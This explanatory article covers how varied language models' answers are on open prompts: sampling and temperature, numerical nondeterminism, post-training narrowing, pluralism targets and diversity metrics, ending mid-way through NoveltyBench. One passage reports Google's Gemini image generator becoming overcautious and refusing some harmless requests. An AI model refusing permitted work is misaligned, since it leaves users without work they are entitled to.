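# How varied language models' answers are when many answers are acceptable, and what that means for safety

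## How a language model picks one answer among many

Output diversity is the extent to which a language model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. A language model is a computer program that continues a text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer requests. Many prompts are *underdetermined*, meaning that several different answers would satisfy them equally well, or nearly so. Examples include requests for a joke, a number between one and ten, or a story about a doctor. The model gives one answer at a time, and how much its answers vary across repeated requests depends on its training and on a few settings when it is used.

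More variation in a model's answers can make it safer or less safe. Differences between repeated answers can reveal an error or a rare failure that would not show up in a single answer, but the same variation occasionally produces a harmful answer. A model whose answers hardly vary is easier to predict, including for attackers, and it repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks the same question.

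### From tokens to whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, describes two steps in producing a token. First, the neural network processes all the text so far and computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Then a separate piece of software, the decoder, uses those probabilities to pick one token, and this is normally the only step that involves chance.

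Given the prompt "Name a suit of playing cards, in one word", a model for which each suit is a single token might assign hearts a probability of 40%, spades 30%, diamonds 20% and clubs 10%. (The figures are invented, and a real model would leave a little for other tokens.) The decoder lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so hearts covers 0 to 0.4, spades covers 0.4 to 0.7, and so on. It then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the suit whose range contains it, so 0.55 gives spades.

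Longer answers come from repeating the same two steps. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the network computes fresh probabilities for the token after it, and the loop runs until the decoder draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

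Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Drawing tokens one at a time from these probabilities is equivalent to drawing a complete answer from the distribution that the product defines. For one prompt and fixed settings, this distribution is the model's *output distribution*, and one answer drawn from it is a *sample*. The *tail* is the low-probability part of the distribution, which contains both rare good answers and rare harmful ones.

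A language model's output distribution is too large to write out in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of twenty tokens. For answers longer than a word or two, the practical way to learn about the distribution is to draw samples from it.

### Temperature and top-p

The user or developer can change the probabilities before the draw. The best-known setting is *temperature*, a number *T* that divides every score before the softmax:

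$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as the network computed them. Dividing the scores by *T* has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. In the card example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.30, so the probability of hearts becomes 0.16/0.30, or 53%.

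| Answer | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1, top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hearts | 53% | 40% | 33% | 44% |
| spades | 30% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| diamonds | 13% | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| clubs | 3% | 10% | 16% | 0% |

(Two of the columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.) Hearts is four times as likely as clubs at temperature 1, sixteen times as likely at temperature 0.5, and twice as likely at temperature 2. A higher temperature brings the four probabilities closer together, but hearts remains the most likely because temperature never changes their order.

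The formula is undefined at *T* = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. Software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually treats it as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

The last column of the table shows *top-p* sampling, also called *nucleus* sampling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. It then sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales those of the tokens it kept so that they add up to 1. With *p* = 0.8, hearts and spades together reach only 70%, so the decoder also keeps diamonds before dropping clubs. The number of tokens kept varies with the context, from one to about a thousand in that paper. *Top-k* sampling,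 a simpler method, always keeps the same number of top-ranked tokens.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposed top-p sampling to fix two problems with text from GPT-2 Large, a small model by later standards. Searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive loops, and sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text. The paper attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together take up a fair share of the probability. Top-p sampling cuts off these unlikely tokens, but when a prompt has many acceptable answers, it can remove good ones too. Clubs is as good an answer as hearts, yet top-p removes it because it is rare. Combining top-p with a low temperature removes even more answers. At temperature 0.5, hearts and spades already add up to 83%, so a top-p of 0.8 removes diamonds as well.

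### Why the sums are exact only for one-token answers

The table gives exact probabilities because each answer is one token long (assuming the model then ends its answer). With longer answers, temperature acts on each token separately, and the effect on complete answers can be surprising.

Lowering the temperature can turn a model's most probable answer into its least probable one, because temperature applies to each token rather than to the complete answer. Suppose a model asked to name a US state answers "Texas" with probability 40%, "New York" with 30% and "New Jersey" with 30%, and "New" is a token of its own. The model first chooses between "Texas" at 40% and "New" at 60%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, which gives 31% and 69%. At the second step "York" and "Jersey" are equally likely, so temperature doesn't change their probabilities,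 and New York and New Jersey end up with about 35% each. If the squaring and rescaling had applied to complete answers, Texas would have risen to 47%.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature is not in general the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers, and call the opposite belief a common misconception. The two differ because, as the derivation in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, temperature rescales at every step by a sum that depends on the tokens so far, whereas sharpening whole answers rescales all of them once by the same constant. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) adds that the two procedures are identical on the final token. In a one-token answer the first token is also the last, which is why the card sums hold. For a paragraph or a story, no one can tell from the temperature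 setting alone how widely the answers will range.

A second complication is that different strings can express the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "What is the most populous nation in North America?", to which "USA", "United States" and "U.S. of A." are all correct answers. These strings split that answer's probability unevenly. GPT-3, an early large model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability.

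The same can happen with the cards if the 40% for hearts consists of 25% for "hearts" and 15% for "Hearts". The most probable single string is then "spades", so greedy decoding returns spades even though hearts is the more probable answer overall. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the strings that express it, so calculating it requires a rule for when two strings count as the same answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied models' answers are, counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By that rule, a story retold with the same plot and new names counts as the same answer. A claim about output diversity therefore has to specify whether it concerns wording or meaning.

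### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding often produces different texts from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a large open model from the Qwen family received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

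Even when a model always picks the highest-scoring token, rounding can lead it to answer the same prompt differently. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits. In an extreme case, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, and to 0.1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. The order of addition varies with the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using the server. Other people's traffic can therefore shift the scores for a prompt very slightly. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different beginning. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that the main cause is the parallel parts of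 a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, since the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave identical results a thousand times.

Fixing the *seed*, the starting number of the pseudo-random generator, cannot remove this source of variation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, the outputs still diverged, though rarely and at only a few token positions. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the effect is greatest in reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, because a small early difference can spread through the whole chain and change the final accuracy.

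When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that the software frameworks companies use to run models have begun to adopt such routines. The routines don't prevent answers from changing for the other reasons Hydari and Iqbal list, such as a provider updating the model or a web search returning new pages.

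The 80 texts about Feynman reflect where the model had near-ties and how busy the server was, so they are not a good measure of the model's output diversity. Some of them may also differ only in wording, as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" nearly do.

### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The first stage produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. Developers run the model over a very large collection of documents and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. After "Name a suit of playing cards", it may well continue with a second quiz question, because documents often do.

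*Post-training* is the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, distinguishes three methods. The first is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model trains on example requests with good replies and learns to imitate the form of those replies.

*Preference training* comes next. A person (or another model) compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. They usually assume that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, which is known as the Bradley-Terry model. They then adjust the language model towards replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where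 it started. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

The third stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which uses tasks where a program can check the result, mainly mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kind of attempt that passes the check more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a recent openly documented family of models, describes training both an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model first on imitation, then on preferences, then on checkable tasks. But it also covers a variant that goes directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. By the end of training, the output distribution is often much narrower than the base model's.

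### The ways a prompt can be open

Whether a narrow distribution is a fault depends on the prompt. Some prompts ask for a random choice, such as Zhang and colleagues' example, "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die". Others set a creative task ("Tell me a riddle") or ask for an opinion ("What's the best car to get in 2023?"). In these cases the user can see that other answers were possible.

Ambiguous wording is easier to overlook as a source of multiple acceptable answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a framework for judging when variation is good or bad, gives the example "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden held the office until 20 January and Donald Trump after that, so each name is correct on one reading. A prompt can also be clear but lack a detail that would settle the answer. "List a capital city in Africa", another prompt from *NoveltyBench*,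 has dozens of correct answers because it does not specify the country. These kinds of prompt overlap. For example, a request for a story about a doctor is a creative task, but it also leaves out the doctor's sex, age and country, so the model has to fill them in.

"What is the capital of France?" has one right answer. The wording can vary harmlessly, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but any variation in meaning is an error. The decoder handles this prompt the same way it handles the cards. If the model gave four suits probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, every sample would be acceptable, but if it gave four cities those same probabilities, with Paris at 40%, six answers in ten would be wrong.

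## Deciding how much a prompt's answers should vary

Before choosing how varied a model's answers should be, a developer needs to know what the answers are for and which parts of them may change. One reply can contain a dose that must be the same every time and a suggestion that could vary, so a single decision about the whole prompt is often too coarse. Once the purpose and the changeable parts are clear, the developer can decide how often each acceptable answer should appear, or whether several should appear together.

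### What the answer is for

Dhingra sorts tasks into four contexts by purpose. In the *epistemic* context, the purpose is factual correctness, and any variation in meaning is an error. In the *interactional* context, it is usefulness to the person asking, which usually favours variation because someone brainstorming wants ideas they haven't seen yet. In the *societal* context, it is fair representation, and sameness is the error because a model that always falls back on the same kind of person or set of values leaves everyone else out. In the *safety* context, it is robustness. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon should refuse however the user words the request, and a company's chatbot that gives two customers different answers to the same question has failed at compliance.

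More varied answers aren't always more useful. Recommendations should fit the user's tastes, although a system that fits those tastes too closely never offers anything new. In long conversations, a model should reply differently to different users but stay consistent with each user from one day to the next.

Most prompts serve more than one of these purposes, so the four contexts work better as a checklist than as separate categories. The developer lists the purposes that apply to a prompt and considers whether each favours variation. Sometimes the purposes conflict. For example, leaving a patient's age and race out of a medical answer avoids stereotypes but can make the diagnosis worse, because both may be clinically relevant. Dhingra acknowledges having no rule for resolving such conflicts.

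### Which parts of the answer may change

Even when variation is welcome, a developer still has to decide what should vary. In *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) divide prompts into eight categories by what a user would consider a meaningful difference between two answers.

| Kind of task | Example | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" | nothing of substance |
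| Several correct answers | "Name one Spanish-speaking country." | which correct answer |
| Random choice | "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice." | which option |
| Problem with one solution | "How many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have?" | the method |
| Problem or design with many solutions | "Design a room that minimizes energy consumption while maintaining comfort." | the solution |
| Encyclopaedia question | "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" | the factual perspective |
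| Creative writing | "Tell me a riddle." | plot, genre, setting, tone and so on |
| Advice or opinion | "What is a good Mother's day gift?" | the view or perspective |

Parts of a reply can vary even when the final answer should not. In the divisors example, the answer is nine, but a model can reach it by listing the divisors in pairs or by factorising 196 into 2² × 7² and multiplying (2 + 1) by (2 + 1).

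Even after a developer has chosen the category, two careful people may disagree about whether two answers differ in the relevant sense. When two of the researchers independently judged 225 pairs of answers, they agreed on 80% of them.

The main point of both schemes is that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task. In both, factual answers may vary in wording, and creative ones should vary in substance. The schemes differ on methods. Dhingra treats differing chains of reasoning as a risk because some lead to wrong results, whereas Jain and colleagues count a second method as useful variety. I think the right choice depends on who uses the answer. A student may learn from seeing two methods, but neither is useful to a program that reads only the final number.

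Each scheme also omits something the other covers. None of the eight categories concerns safety, so a question about medication would count simply as a request for advice, where views may differ. In creative writing, Jain and colleagues, like *NoveltyBench*, look for more than a change of names. But changing the name of a doctor in a story may change the sex and background that readers infer, which is the variation that matters for representation.

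Neither scheme determines how often a model should give each acceptable answer. If a prompt asks for a die roll, each face should come up one-sixth of the time. But some prompts, such as a request to name a Spanish-speaking country, don't specify the proportions, so the developer has to choose them. Jain and colleagues remark that it might be acceptable for a model to favour the best-known countries.

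### Choosing a target

The model has five main options. It can give one consistent answer, give every acceptable answer an equal chance, match the spread of answers in some human population, present several views in one answer, or ask the user what they meant.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that answer A would serve 60% of the people who send a prompt and answer B the other 40%, and that the model can't tell which group a user belongs to. (The figures are invented.)

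| Target | Users served | Users who want A | Users who want B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| A and B in proportion to demand | 52% | 60% | 40% |
| Equal chances | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 60% of users want one answer and 40% want another, a model that gives the answers in those proportions will satisfy 52% of users on average when each asks once (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving the majority's answer would satisfy 60%, and it serves the most people under any uneven split. But the minority would never get their answer, however often they asked. If the model gave each answer with equal probability, three-quarters of each group would get theirs within two tries. The model could also serve everyone by including both answers in a longer reply, or by asking a clarifying question, which would add a turn.

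**One consistent answer** is the obvious target when only one answer is correct. It also has advantages when several answers are acceptable, because it is easy to check and people who ask the same question get the same treatment. The disadvantage is that every copy of the model makes the same choice for everyone who asks.

A consistent default does less harm if users can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. They distinguish *default collapse*, in which a model rarely departs from one view unless told to, from *steerability loss*, in which it can no longer express another view even when told to. A model can have default collapse without steerability loss.

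To see whether one leads to the other, they trained three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable choices, such as a collectivist and an individualist one, and always trained towards the same side. Models that learned by imitation soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when explicitly told to, even on topics left out of training. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which choice matched the requested view. Further training on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default in place. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how steerable commercial models are. It suggests that a developer who wants a narrow default should test separately whether users can still change it.

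**Equal chances** suit dice, lotteries and other cases where the user has asked for randomness. They also avoid favouring any option. But they require a list of the options, and different lists give different results. If a fictional character is equally likely to come from any of the 193 member states of the United Nations, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, supplies as many characters as India. Nobody can write a complete list of possible stories or jokes.

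**Matching a population** avoids that problem by taking the proportions from people. It is the natural target for simulating a survey, and it gives minority views a share of the answers. But the developer must choose the population, and that choice may determine the result. The target is also wrong for factual questions, because if a fifth of a population believes something false, a matching model will assert it a fifth of the time. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers write down a "pluralism target", a distribution specifying how often each perspective should appear, and apply it only to prompts where several perspectives belong. This makes the developer's choice explicit, but the choice is still as difficult to make.

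**Giving several views in one answer** lets a user who asks only once see the alternatives. This works well for advice and for questions on which informed people disagree, but badly for requests like "tell me a joke". It can also make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one, and someone still has to decide which views to include and which comes first.

Asking a clarifying question makes sense when the user knows something the model doesn't and a wrong guess would cause serious problems. It is a nuisance when a wrong guess is easy to correct, and it may be useless when the model is working on a long task with nobody there to answer. It also can't settle questions of representation, because a user who asks for one story doesn't control the mix of characters in everyone else's stories.

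*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to accommodate people who disagree. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable answers together. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.) A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts whichever perspective someone specifies. Overton and distributional pluralism are alternatives when a prompt names no perspective. A steerable model could follow either one for such prompts, or give a single default answer.

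### Variety inside one answer and across answers

Overton pluralism calls for variety within each response and distributional pluralism for variety across responses, so a test that measures only one can mislead. If a question has four good answers, one assistant might list all four every time, while another might pick one at random. Each user of the first assistant sees four options, but its output diversity in meaning is zero because every sample has the same content. The second assistant has high output diversity, but each of its users sees only one option and may not realise there were others.

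Dhingra calls these intra-response pluralism and inter-response diversity, and reports that current models tend towards the first at the expense of the second. That may suit a person seeking advice, but someone who wants 500 different short stories gets little from a model that fits several outlines into each reply and repeats the same outlines every time.

Generally, a model should give several options in one answer when the user needs to compare them. If each user needs only one option, or the answer can hold only one, the model should vary which option it gives from one answer to the next.

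### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Developers have already made many of these choices. OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explains why it sets defaults. A request for code, for example, doesn't reveal whether the user wants an explanation or only a program that runs. OpenAI considers it impractical for a model to work this out from general principles each time, and thinks that doing so would make the model less predictable. Most such defaults are "guidelines", which context can override without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

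That version also treats a wrong guess about the user's meaning as a safety risk. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. It tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that underspecified instructions matter most in agentic work, where the model must fill in details itself while controlling side effects.

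On 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in its Model Spec how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and on 29 October it reorganised the whole document. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* summarises the new advice on ambiguous questions, which is that the model should cover all the possibilities if it can and ask for clarification as needed. The model may also use what it already knows about the user. In an example described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user wants help comparing job offers, and the model may apply a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

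The rule for contested questions is stricter. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example in which users who have described themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view. In Sorensen's terms, the default is Overton pluralism, with steering available on explicit request. This allows less adaptation than Dierking and colleagues recommend, since they would have a model adapt to a perspective it infers from the conversation. The two positions are easier to reconcile for recipes than for court rulings. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*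 notes that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic puts more weight on judgement than on rules and asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several, so giving only one could be too literal. Offering several puts the variety inside a single answer. On political and other contested subjects, Anthropic asks Claude by default to give balanced information and generally keep its own opinions to itself, but also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

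So both companies favour giving several views in one answer when reasonable people disagree. This helps with questions and advice, but helps little with a story that can have only one main character.

### Three prompts worked through

Dhingra gives the example "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" To be correct and safe, every answer should include the same maximum doses, dangerous drug combinations, and symptoms that need urgent care. To be useful, each answer should also cover a range of treatments, including medicines and therapy, because a person in pain may ask only once. If the model picked one treatment at random, one user would hear only about exercise and another only about opioids, and neither could compare them.

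A clarifying question is also useful here, because the user's age, other illnesses and current medicines can change which options are safe. But the model should give the warnings without waiting for a reply. Each answer should state the same limits, offer several options within them, and ask about whatever would change the advice. The wording and the order of the options can vary freely across samples.

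Joe Biden and Donald Trump are both correct answers to "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?", depending on the date. It would still be a mistake to accept different names from different samples, as the eight categories would if this were treated as a prompt with several correct answers. The person asking probably has a date in mind, and the wrong name would mislead them, whereas someone who asks for a Spanish-speaking country can use whichever one they get.

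The other targets are no better. A model that matched the calendar would answer "Joe Biden", with no explanation, about one time in twenty, and a model that gave both names equal chances would do so half the time. Always answering "Donald Trump" would be right for about 95% of the year but would leave out the handover. Asking a clarifying question would take longer than giving the full answer, which fits in a sentence: Biden until 20 January, Trump from then on. Every sample should give that answer unless the conversation has already settled the date. Asking would be better if a question had thirty readings instead of two.

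When a user asks a model to "write a story about a doctor", the plot, setting and tone should vary from one sample to the next, and so should the doctor's sex and background. A story with one doctor can include only one option for each of these details, and asking the user about every unstated detail would be tiresome. The variety therefore has to come from differences between answers, so the developer needs a distribution over the options.

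If a developer doesn't decide how much a prompt's answers should vary, the model's training determines it. Reviewing earlier research, Dhingra reports that models given underspecified prompts disproportionately depict majority populations and often leave out non-binary and transgender people altogether. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek and colleagues, 2023) measured a related default. The researchers gave four models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs, and asked whom the pronoun meant. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the job that matched the stereotype for that gender. The study tested pronouns in 2023 models, so its figures don't show how often a current model makes the doctor in its stories a man. A developer would need to sample stories from that model to find out.

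No distribution for the doctor's gender is neutral. Matching the medical workforce gives mostly men if the workforce is Japan's and mostly women if it is Latvia's. It also reproduces in fiction the effects of whatever kept people out of medicine in the past. An even split between men and women avoids both problems but leaves out non-binary doctors. Equal thirds would make them far more common than they are in any country, and matching the population would make them rare. For a story with no stated time or place, an even split with some room for non-binary characters seems easier to defend than copying one country's workforce. Other developers could reasonably choose differently, but it matters most that they write the choice down so that someone can test it.

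Dhingra distinguishes *erasure*, where a group doesn't appear, from *stereotyping*, where it appears only in certain roles. Even if half the doctors in a model's stories were women, they could all be gentle paediatricians. The developer therefore has to check how the doctor's sex and background combine with the plot, as well as how often each appears.

The target should also not apply when the prompt supplies the missing detail. Google got this wrong in February 2024 with the image generator in Gemini, its AI assistant. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures that included people of colour in uniform, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at the company, wrote that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that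 the model had become far more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests.

A range of people is a sensible target for "a doctor". The failure was using that target for prompts whose historical setting had already narrowed the acceptable answers. Text models can make the same kind of error. When Jain and colleagues asked models for different answers without specifying what kind of difference the task allowed, the models gave about two distinct answers, on average, in five attempts at a question with a single correct answer.

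## Measuring how varied the answers are

A target such as an even split of men and women among a model's fictional doctors only helps if someone tests the model against it. The test has six steps: choose prompts, fix the settings, draw *K* samples for each prompt, decide when two answers count as the same, compute a score, and compare the score with a baseline. Deciding when answers count as the same and choosing the baseline take the most judgement, and the main dispute in this field depends on both.

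### Drawing the samples

Developers should draw the prompts from the use they care about. Choosing the prompts before seeing any answers is safest, since a prompt that makes a memorable example may get unusually narrow answers. Developers should also report results for each kind of prompt separately, because an average over die rolls, riddles and car recommendations can hide poor results on just one of them.

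Each sample needs a fresh conversation, or the model can read its earlier answers and avoid them. The temperature, top-p, length limit and any standing instructions must stay the same, and anyone who publishes a score should publish these settings too. Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 for *NoveltyBench* because they wanted the best case for diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Because their sampling settings differed, the two teams' scores would not be comparable even if they had used the same measure.

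Recent studies draw between 8 and 50 samples per prompt. That is enough to find a model's most common answers, but it reveals little about the rare ones.

### Scores for answers that are easy to sort

When every answer falls into a clear group, as with the suits of cards, two numbers summarise the spread well. The *effective number of answers* is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

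$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. The formula gives 4 if the four suits are equally likely and 1 if the same suit always comes up. The model that names hearts, spades, diamonds and clubs with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% has 3.6 effective answers, which means its answers are as varied as those of a model choosing evenly among 3.6 options.

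The *collision probability* is the chance that two independent samples match:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

For the same model, the chance that two samples match is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30%. Lowering the temperature to one third cubes each probability before rescaling, which changes the percentages from 40/30/20/10 to 64/27/8/1. The effective number of answers then falls to 2.4, and the chance of a match rises to 49%.

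| Probabilities of the four suits (%) | Effective number of answers | Chance that two samples match | Different suits expected in 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 4.0 | 25% | 3.8 |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 3.6 | 30% | 3.5 |
| 64 / 27 / 8 / 1 | 2.4 | 49% | 2.6 |

The last column shows the simplest measure, the number of different answers. This count depends heavily on the number of samples. With a thousand samples, all three models would almost certainly show four suits, even though the third names clubs only once in a hundred tries. A count can therefore be interpreted only if the number of samples is known.

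The tester doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate them from samples. The share of matching pairs among the samples is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability at any sample size, but a noisy one when there are few pairs. The effective number tends to be too low when there are few samples, and three samples can never give a value above three. It can also be the same for two equally common answers as for one very common answer and many rare ones, so it helps to report the share of the most common answer as well.

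### Scores for longer texts

Two jokes or stories are almost never identical, so the tester can either sort them into groups by some rule and then use the scores above, or measure how similar the texts are.

The similarity measures that need the least computation compare wording. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the *distinct n-grams* score is the number of different n-grams in the samples divided by the total number. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs in total, four of them different, for a score of 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow past like water" share no two-word runs and score 1, although they express nearly the same idea. A related score, Self-BLEU, measures the overlap of words and phrases between samples, so lower values mean more variety, as *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes.

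The distinct n-grams score falls as the pool of text grows, because later samples repeat common phrases. Comparing 50 answers from a model with three from people would make the model look repetitive even if it wasn't. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) avoided this by comparing two answers at a time. For each pair, they divided the number of four-character strings found in both answers by the number found in at least one (the *Jaccard similarity*), then averaged over pairs. They used characters because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. Karouzos and colleagues instead divided the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from a uniform random draw.

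Other measures aim at meaning. An *embedding* model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and texts about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The *mean embedding distance* is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of samples:

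$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of sample *i*. Many studies report the average similarity itself, in which case a high number means little variety.

A *contradiction score* comes from a classifier that reads two texts and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the version Karouzos and colleagues used, an average above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. The score suits questions of opinion, where two answers in similar language may take opposite sides. But a high score can be hard to interpret. One model's answers on contested moral and political topics still contradicted one another after their embeddings had moved much closer together, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the answers reflected a range of positions or were merely incoherent.

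The *Vendi score* extends the effective number to texts that are partly alike. The tester fills a *K*-by-*K* table with the similarity of every pair, divides it by *K*, computes the table's eigenvalues (numbers that show how many independent patterns it contains), and puts them into the entropy formula in place of the probabilities:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score ranges from 1, when all the samples are identical, to *K*, when no two samples are at all similar. Suppose two cards have a similarity of 1 if their suits match and 0 if they don't. Ten cards with four hearts, three spades, two diamonds and one club then score 3.6, the same as the effective number. When similarities can fall between 0 and 1, the score depends on the embedding model. Two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.7 count as about 1.5 answers, even if a reader would call them completely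 different ideas.

### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each prompt ten times, and a program groups together answers that a user would find equivalent.

To build the sorting program, the researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. The program compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group. It puts the answer in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The *distinct* score is the number of groups after *k* answers.

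The program makes a fair number of mistakes. The researchers report its accuracy on 100 held-out pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. The program compares an answer with several groups in turn, so one wrong match can merge two ideas, and the same ten answers in a different order might give a different count.

A model could score well on distinct answers by producing ten different bad ones, so Zhang and colleagues added a *utility* score. It imagines a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability *p*, which they set at 0.8:

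$$\text{utility} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\, u_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}}$$

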